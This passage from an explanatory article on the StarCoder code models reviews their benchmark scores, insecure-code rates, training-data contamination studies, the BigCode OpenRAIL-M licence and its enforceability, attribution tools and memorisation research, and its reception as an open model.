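| Java | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| Swift | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Ruby | 17.3% | 28.6% |

Averaged over all 19 languages, StarCoderBase scores 21.9% and code-cushman-001 scores 21.8%. They are this close only because the OpenAI model fails almost completely on Julia, a language for scientific computing. Without Julia, code-cushman-001 leads by about a point. So "matches" is fair for most languages, but "outperforms" holds for only a few, and StarCoderBase clearly loses on Ruby and on Swift, the language that BigCode left out by mistake. Li and colleagues overstate two of the losses in their discussion, where they write that code-cushman-001 leads by more than 5% on C++ and Java. The gaps in their table are 0.03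 and 3.4 points.

StarCoderBase beat two other open models, CodeGen-Multi and the 13-billion-parameter Chinese model CodeGeeX, in all 19 languages. StarCoder beat SantaCoder by 11 to 18 points at filling in missing lines.

The extra Python training lowered StarCoder's scores in some other languages. It scored 1.2% on Ruby, down from StarCoderBase's 17.3%, and 0.1% on Racket, down from 11.8%. But its scores on Swift and R rose by 5 to 6 points, and Li and colleagues could only speculate about why extra Python would help with other languages. StarCoderBase was the safer choice for work in several languages.

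### Insecure code

A program can pass its tests and still be open to attack. Li and colleagues tested for security flaws with Asleep at the Keyboard, a benchmark of programming situations where a known type of flaw is easy to introduce. They used 40 situations in C and Python and generated 25 programs for each. About 40% of StarCoderBase's valid programs contained the relevant flaw, compared with 42% for code-cushman-001. With only 40 situations, that difference could easily be due to chance.

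Code counted as valid if it had no syntax errors. By that measure, StarCoderBase did worst of the four models when writing from left to right, with 855 valid programs out of 1,000, compared with 964 from code-cushman-001. The OpenAI model therefore produced slightly more programs that were both valid and free of the security flaw being tested, 556 against 515. Li and colleagues' statement that StarCoderBase had the highest rate of valid code is true only when it could also see the code after the gap. In that mode, 987 programs were valid, and 36% of those were insecure. In both modes, a programmer who accepted StarCoderBase's suggestions unchecked in situations like these would often have introduced a security hole.

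### Benchmark answers in the training data

All these scores are valid only if the model had not seen the answers during training. Before training StarCoder, BigCode searched its data for text from several benchmarks and removed the files that matched, including 558 Python files. But a text search misses solutions with different spacing or variable names. BigCode had published the data, so other researchers could check it for any solutions that remained.

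In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software benchmarks with StarCoder's Python, Java and C/C++ training files. They searched for near-duplicates automatically, then had experienced programmers check every candidate. In the main benchmarks used to test StarCoder, they found near-duplicates for only 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems and 4 of MBPP's 974, and for none of DS-1000's.

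Some other benchmarks overlapped much more with the training data. It contained all 40 problems in QuixBugs, a set of small programs with bugs to fix, because someone had copied the whole benchmark to GitHub. It also contained 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a later benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that The Stack v2, the source for BigCode's next models, contained about 70% of the fixes from six bug-fixing benchmarks.

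In the Yale study *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found matching solutions in The Stack for 18.9% of HumanEval problems and 20.8% of MBPP problems. They looked for matches anywhere inside a file and included code with the same structure but different names. When they left out the matched problems, StarCoderBase's score fell from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval and from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP.

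The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Many HumanEval solutions are a few lines long, and programmers will often write the same lines without having seen the benchmark. The matched problems may also be easier. Riddell and colleagues checked this for MBPP with two other model families, Pythia and CodeGen-NL, trained on different data. Those models generally did worse on the problems with a match in The Stack, while the StarCoderBase models did better, so having seen similar code probably helped StarCoderBase on MBPP. The check is less informative for HumanEval because many of the same solutions also appear in the other models' training data.

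*The Fault in our Stars* (2024) looked for copies of HumanEval's reference solutions in the models' output. It found no exact copies from SantaCoder or StarCoder and hardly any that differed only in names, and concluded that there was no contamination. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can benefit from having seen a solution without repeating it word for word.

None of these studies can show whether leakage favoured StarCoder over code-cushman-001, because OpenAI never published the training data for code-cushman-001. DS-1000 is the best evidence that StarCoder was the better model for Python, because StarCoder had a large lead on it with no detected leakage.

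### How the scores aged

StarCoder led open models for less than four months, until Meta released Code Llama in August 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeekCoder in November, and BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) compared all four. They had each model generate one program per problem, always using the most probable next token, so the scores differ slightly from the earlier ones.

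| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 50.6% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 31.7% | 57.4% |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 37.8% | 62.4% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 46.3% | 66.2% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 48.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder, 33 billion | 54.3% | 73.2% |

Within ten months of StarCoderBase's release, StarCoder2-3B roughly matched its overall performance with a fifth of the parameters, though it scored lower on Scala (18.9% against 28.8%). The smaller model had trained for longer, on 3.1 trillion tokens, and the new dataset, The Stack v2, was four times larger. Part of that growth came from including code with no licence, which BigCode had previously excluded on principle.

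Lozhkov and colleagues kept fill-in-the-middle in StarCoder2 but replaced multi-query attention with grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. The 15-billion-parameter model has four sets per layer. Its key-value cache takes 80 KiB per token, four times as much as StarCoder's but a twelfth of what ordinary multi-head attention would need.

By 2026 HumanEval was of little use for comparing the best models, which scored above 90% according to *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026). Leakage had also become much worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 100% on HumanEval. When the testers let it keep writing after its answers, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark's problems and their reference solutions. If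 every leaked problem counts as wrong, its score is 3.7%.

Developers now mostly test code models as agents that work through a whole repository, which is far beyond what StarCoder could do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, solved 84% of 89 such tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, and 68% after testers changed the requirements or the starting code. Leakage affects these benchmarks too. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found signs of prior exposure in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model it tested.

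Scores are lower on code that the models cannot have seen. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (September 2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private company codebases, such as fixing billing and calculating taxes. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts.

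## The licence, the attribution tools and the reception

### What the licence allows and forbids

BigCode released StarCoder under the BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 licence. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and the M means it covers a model. The text, reprinted in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, including in commercial products. This permission has no time limit, but it ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent. BigCode claims no rights in the code the model writes.

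The licence bans 14 uses, listed in Attachment A. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, write or spread malware, defame or harass anyone, or impersonate people to deceive. They may not use it to spread provable falsehoods or personal data in order to harm others. They also may not use it to discriminate, exploit vulnerable groups, replace professional medical advice, or make fully automated decisions in courts, policing, immigration and asylum.

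Two of the 14 bans concern labelling. Automatically generated contracts must be marked as such, and nobody may publish machine-generated content without saying that a machine generated it. BigCode applies the second rule to code in its FAQ on the licence, giving the example of a company that must tell users of its coding assistant that a model writes the suggestions. Read literally, the rule also covers a programmer who accepts a suggestion from StarCoder and publishes the program on GitHub without a label. Ordinary users probably broke this rule more often than any of the other bans.

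BigCode adapted the licence from one that BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, wrote for its models, and added the malware ban. BigCode argues that the word "malware" already implies an intent to harm. A security tester who has a client's permission to use StarCoder to write an attack on the client's systems therefore probably complies with the licence.

### What changed after SantaCoder

SantaCoder came out under CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* page describes it as an interim version, to be replaced when the main model came out. Comparing the bans in BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022) with those in v1 shows that BigCode narrowed several of them:

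| Use | Version 0.1 (SantaCoder) | Version 1 (StarCoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading personal data | Banned if the data can be used to harm someone | Banned if the purpose is to harm others |
| Discrimination | Banned if intended, or if it is the effect | Banned if intended |
| Impersonation | Banned without the person's consent | Banned if meant to deceive |
| Medical advice | Banned | Banned as a substitute for professional advice |
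| Courts, policing, immigration, asylum | No producing information for these purposes | No fully automated decisions |

Li and colleagues call v1 "more commercially viable", and the table shows part of the reason. Suppose a company uses the model to help sort job applications, and the software rejects older applicants more often without anyone intending it. The company would have breached the discrimination ban in 0.1 but not the one in v1. It might still have broken employment law, and therefore the licence's ban on illegal use. Because intent is harder to prove than effect, the new wording protects careless users as well as innocent ones.

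Other changes made the licence stricter. The copyright permission in version 0.1 was described as "irrevocable". Version 1 drops that word and makes compliance with Attachment A an explicit condition of the permission. This helps the licensor argue that a user who breaks a ban is infringing copyright as well as breaching a contract. Under version 0.1, a model trained on SantaCoder's output counted as a derivative only if the developer wanted it to perform similarly to SantaCoder. Version 1 has no such limit, so it may cover any model trained on code generated by StarCoder.

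The change that mattered most to companies was to the rule for passing on the bans. Version 0.1 required anyone who shared a modified model to impose at least the same bans on the next user. Version 1 also allows "a similar set of restrictions" if they accomplish the same purpose.

### Selling a fine-tuned StarCoder

A company might train StarCoder further on its own code and sell access to the result as an online coding assistant. BigCode's questions and answers cover almost the same case. The fine-tuned model counts as a modification, and selling online access counts as sharing it, even though customers never receive the weights. This is broader than the GPL, which places no obligations on a company that only runs modified software on its own servers.

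The company must put the bans into its terms of service. Version 1 of BigCode's licence lets the company reword them to match its other contracts, or move them to the product documentation if the contract obliges customers to follow the documentation. The company must also give customers a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices, and supply documentation at least as good as StarCoder's, including a description of its changes. It doesn't have to publish its fine-tuned weights or training data, or share its revenue.

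If a customer then uses the assistant to write ransomware, the company can close the account under its own terms. The company would itself have breached BigCode's licence if it had left the malware ban out of those terms. It is less clear whether a contract that bans only "illegal use" would comply, because it would cover ransomware almost everywhere but not unlabelled machine-written articles, which are legal in many places. Under BigCode's guidance, different wording must serve the same purpose, and only a court could decide whether a particular contract does.

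### Who could enforce the bans

The licensor would have to enforce the bans, and the licence defines the licensor only as the owners of the rights or someone they authorise. It names no company, court or governing law. ServiceNow and Hugging Face would presumably be responsible for enforcement. The licence gives no right to sue to those the bans protect, such as a hospital locked out of its computers by ransomware.

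The licensor would also have trouble finding out about a breach. Version 1 of the licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigCode admits that the model has no built-in mechanism for this. Whoever hosts the model online can cut off a customer, but nobody can switch off a copy on a private machine or see what its owner does with it. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) favour licences that restrict use, and one of them, Danish Contractor, helped write BigCode's, but their paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, describes the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Scanning software can show that a product contains a restricted model, but is much less useful for showing what people do with it.

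Developers can also fail to pass on the bans when they build on one another's models. *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) found that 220 of 366 code models had no licence information. Someone who downloads one of these has no easy way to learn whether it was built on a restricted model.

McDuff and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2025, clauses of this kind had not been tested in court. The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson doubt that courts would enforce them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they report that no model developer had sought damages or a court order over such terms. They argue that copyright may not protect model weights at all, in which case there is nothing to license. BigCode could still rely on contract law, since users must accept the licence before downloading StarCoder from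 its official page. But someone who gets the files from a friend has not accepted the licence. The bans probably influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but do little to stop criminals.

### Tracing code back to its source

The licence does nothing to credit programmers whose code StarCoder reproduces. To address this, BigCode built two tools that let users check the model's output against its training data. Hughes and colleagues report that BigCode released a first version with SantaCoder and a similar one with StarCoder. It also built the checks into its demonstration plug-in for the VS Code editor.

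The first tool is a quick test based on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a piece of text, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check a new piece of text, it computes the positions in the same way. If any of the bits is 0, the text was never added. If all of them are 1, the text is probably in the data, but other pieces may have set those bits between them. With k hash functions, n stored pieces and m bits, the chance of such a false match is about

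(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

BigCode's filter covers strings of 50 characters and takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the training data. Splitting 816 GB of text into non-overlapping strings of that length gives about 16 billion of them, or roughly 13 bits of the filter for each. With nine hash functions, about 0.2% of strings absent from the data would match by accident. Storing a string from every starting position would leave only a quarter of a bit for each, far too little, so the filter almost certainly stores non-overlapping strings. In that case, a copied passage triggers a match only if it contains a complete stored string. A passage of 99 characters always does, but one of 60 characters does only about a fifth of the time.

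Renaming a variable can defeat this test. Take this code:

```
for user in users:
    if user.age >= limit:
        adults.append(user)
```

If the model writes `person` instead of `user`, the longest unchanged stretch in these lines is 37 characters, so no 50-character string matches and the filter finds nothing.

The second tool is a search engine over the full training files, and it copes better with small changes. It splits code into overlapping pieces of three characters, so that `total` becomes `tot`, `ota` and `tal`, and ranks files by how many pieces they share with the query. The ranking formula, BM25, gives each shared piece a score of

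w × f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L/A))

and adds up the scores. Here w is a weight that is higher for rarer pieces, f is the number of times the piece occurs in the file, L is the file's length and A is the average length. In a file of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45w and ten give 0.89w, so a file can't reach the top merely by repeating a common piece. Most pieces of the code above survive the renaming, and the original file would probably still rank high.

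The search shows which repository each file came from and under what licence, so the user can add the missing notice. But it always ranks some file first, even if the model didn't copy it, so the user has to compare that file with the generated code and decide whether it was copied. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither tool separates protected code from boilerplate that thousands of projects share. Both cover only the files used in training, so they miss anything a company added when it fine-tuned the model. The licence shown may also be wrong, for the reasons described earlier.

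The main limitation of the attribution tools is that someone has to use them. BigCode's guidance leaves it to users to look up generated code and comply with the licence of any code it matches. A programmer who uses StarCoder through another company's product gets no warning of a match unless that company adds one.

### How often the models copy

Researchers have measured copying in the original StarCoder, in a model derived from it and in StarCoder2. Their results range from less than 1 per cent to more than half, mostly because they tested for different things.

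*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) describes a test of the original StarCoder in which researchers generated 20,000 texts without a prompt and used a statistical measure to pick the 100 most likely to be memorised. Of these, 75 contained more than six lines that also appeared word for word on GitHub. This shows that StarCoder can reproduce long passages, but not how often it does so, because the researchers had selected the most suspicious outputs. One output matched a file on GitHub except for the email address, which suggests that BigCode's removal of personal data had worked there, but the output still included the file's cryptocurrency addresses unchanged.

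In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to ordinary use on WizardCoder-15B, a fine-tuned version of StarCoder. They gave it the openings of 10,000 Python functions from StarCoder's training data and asked it to complete them. They counted a result as copied only if the original had more than ten lines and some branching, the texts were similar, and at least one comment was identical. By this standard, WizardCoder copied 24 functions, and 31 of another 10,000. It copied none of 20,000 functions that were not in its training data, so the standard seems to exclude coincidence, but it must also miss some copying because a function without comments cannot qualify.

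In the same study, StarCoder2-15B-Instruct copied 13 of 4,187 widely reused functions. When Xu and colleagues asked it which licence applied, it answered correctly for three of the 13.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, report a far higher figure for StarCoder2-15B. They took 1,000 passages of Java from its training data and prompted the model with the first 250 tokens of each. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 54.9% of cases. But they had chosen passages with more than three duplicates in the data, and models memorise repeated text most easily. With a prompt of only 100 tokens, the rate was 45.5%.

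Even that overstates memorisation. Salerno and colleagues ran the same 100-token test on repeated passages from Java files filtered to exclude anything in The Stack, and StarCoder2-15B completed 30% of those too. Some of these passages may be text the filter missed, such as standard licence notices, and the model could complete others because Java is repetitive and easy to guess. For passages that occurred only once in those files, the rate was about 2%.

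Copying a substantial function seems to be rare, at a few cases per thousand even when the prompt comes from the training data. A company that generates millions of functions would still produce many copies, which BigCode's tools can help find.

### Was StarCoder open source?

On the day of the release, SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow and Hugging Face release open-source AI model for generating code* (2023) called StarCoder open source. BigCode states that the licence restricts use and so does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source. ServiceNow's press release (2023) likewise contrasted the licence with "traditional open-source software". The journalists' mistake was understandable, because the same release quoted Leandro von Werra, BigCode's co-leader, calling the project "a testament to the potential of open-source", and SiliconANGLE repeated the quotation.

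The OSI objects on principle, because its definition of open-source software rules out restrictions on the field in which people use a program, however harmful that field may be. In 2024 it published a separate definition for AI, in which it also asks developers to release their code and, where possible, their training data. StarCoder does unusually well on code and data but fails because of the use restrictions in Attachment A. By contrast, DeepSeek released R1's weights without use restrictions, under the MIT licence, but did not publish its training data.

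Attachment A also contradicts the Free Software Foundation's starting principle that users should be free to run a program for any purpose. The foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, adds the practical argument in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012) that a state that wants to torture people will ignore a software licence that forbids it. The weak enforcement of BigCode's bans supports this view.

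Defenders of the bans think developers share responsibility for foreseeable harm. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) proposed such licences to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable. BigCode argues that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm while releasing it openly. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but not to Stallman's point, because a ban that nobody can enforce prevents little harm.

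The licences caught on for a time. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which analyses SantaCoder's licence among others, found that RAIL licences were the second most common type. McDuff and colleagues cite earlier work in which licences with use restrictions rose from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20% of models within 18 months. In their own 2025 count, the share was 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. This suggests a decline, although they stress continuing growth.

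### Press coverage and products

The press mostly presented StarCoder as a competitor to Copilot. In TechRadar's *HuggingFace and ServiceNow reveal Github Copilot rival*, Hale wrote that Copilot finally had "a worthy rival" and called StarCoder an "AI assistant for developers". Voicebot's *Hugging Face Introduces Generative AI Coding Assistant StarCoder* described StarCoder as a free alternative.

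StarCoder was free to download, but it was not a finished assistant. A Copilot subscriber only installs a plug-in, and GitHub runs the model and chooses which parts of the project to send to it. StarCoder's users downloaded 31 GB of weights and had to find the hardware and software to run them. BigCode had also trained the model to continue code, not to follow instructions, so it needed a carefully written prompt to behave like an assistant. Comparing StarCoder with the model inside Copilot would have been fairer than comparing it with the whole product.

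Other developers filled some of StarCoder's gaps. WizardCoder is a version of StarCoder trained further on programming instructions, and Xu and colleagues list its HumanEval score as 52.4%, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder. Hugging Face made a conversational version called StarChat, and in August 2023 it announced SafeCoder, a commercial assistant that companies could run on their own servers and adapt to their own code. The company Defog built SQLCoder, which turns English questions into database queries.

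SantaCoder was a research test, and the known responses to it came mainly from researchers. It won the best paper award at a 2023 workshop on deep learning for code, and later studies used it to investigate memorisation and leaked benchmarks. About six weeks after SantaCoder's release, BigCode's organisers presented the project to the European Parliament's Innovation Lab at the lab's invitation.

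BigCode's strongest outside endorsement was for its openness. In May 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, gave StarCoder 85 points out of 100, the highest score among 14 developers and well above the average of 58. The index measures how much developers disclose about matters such as training data, labour, computing and use policies. Developers earn credit for publishing a list of banned uses, whether or not anyone can enforce it.
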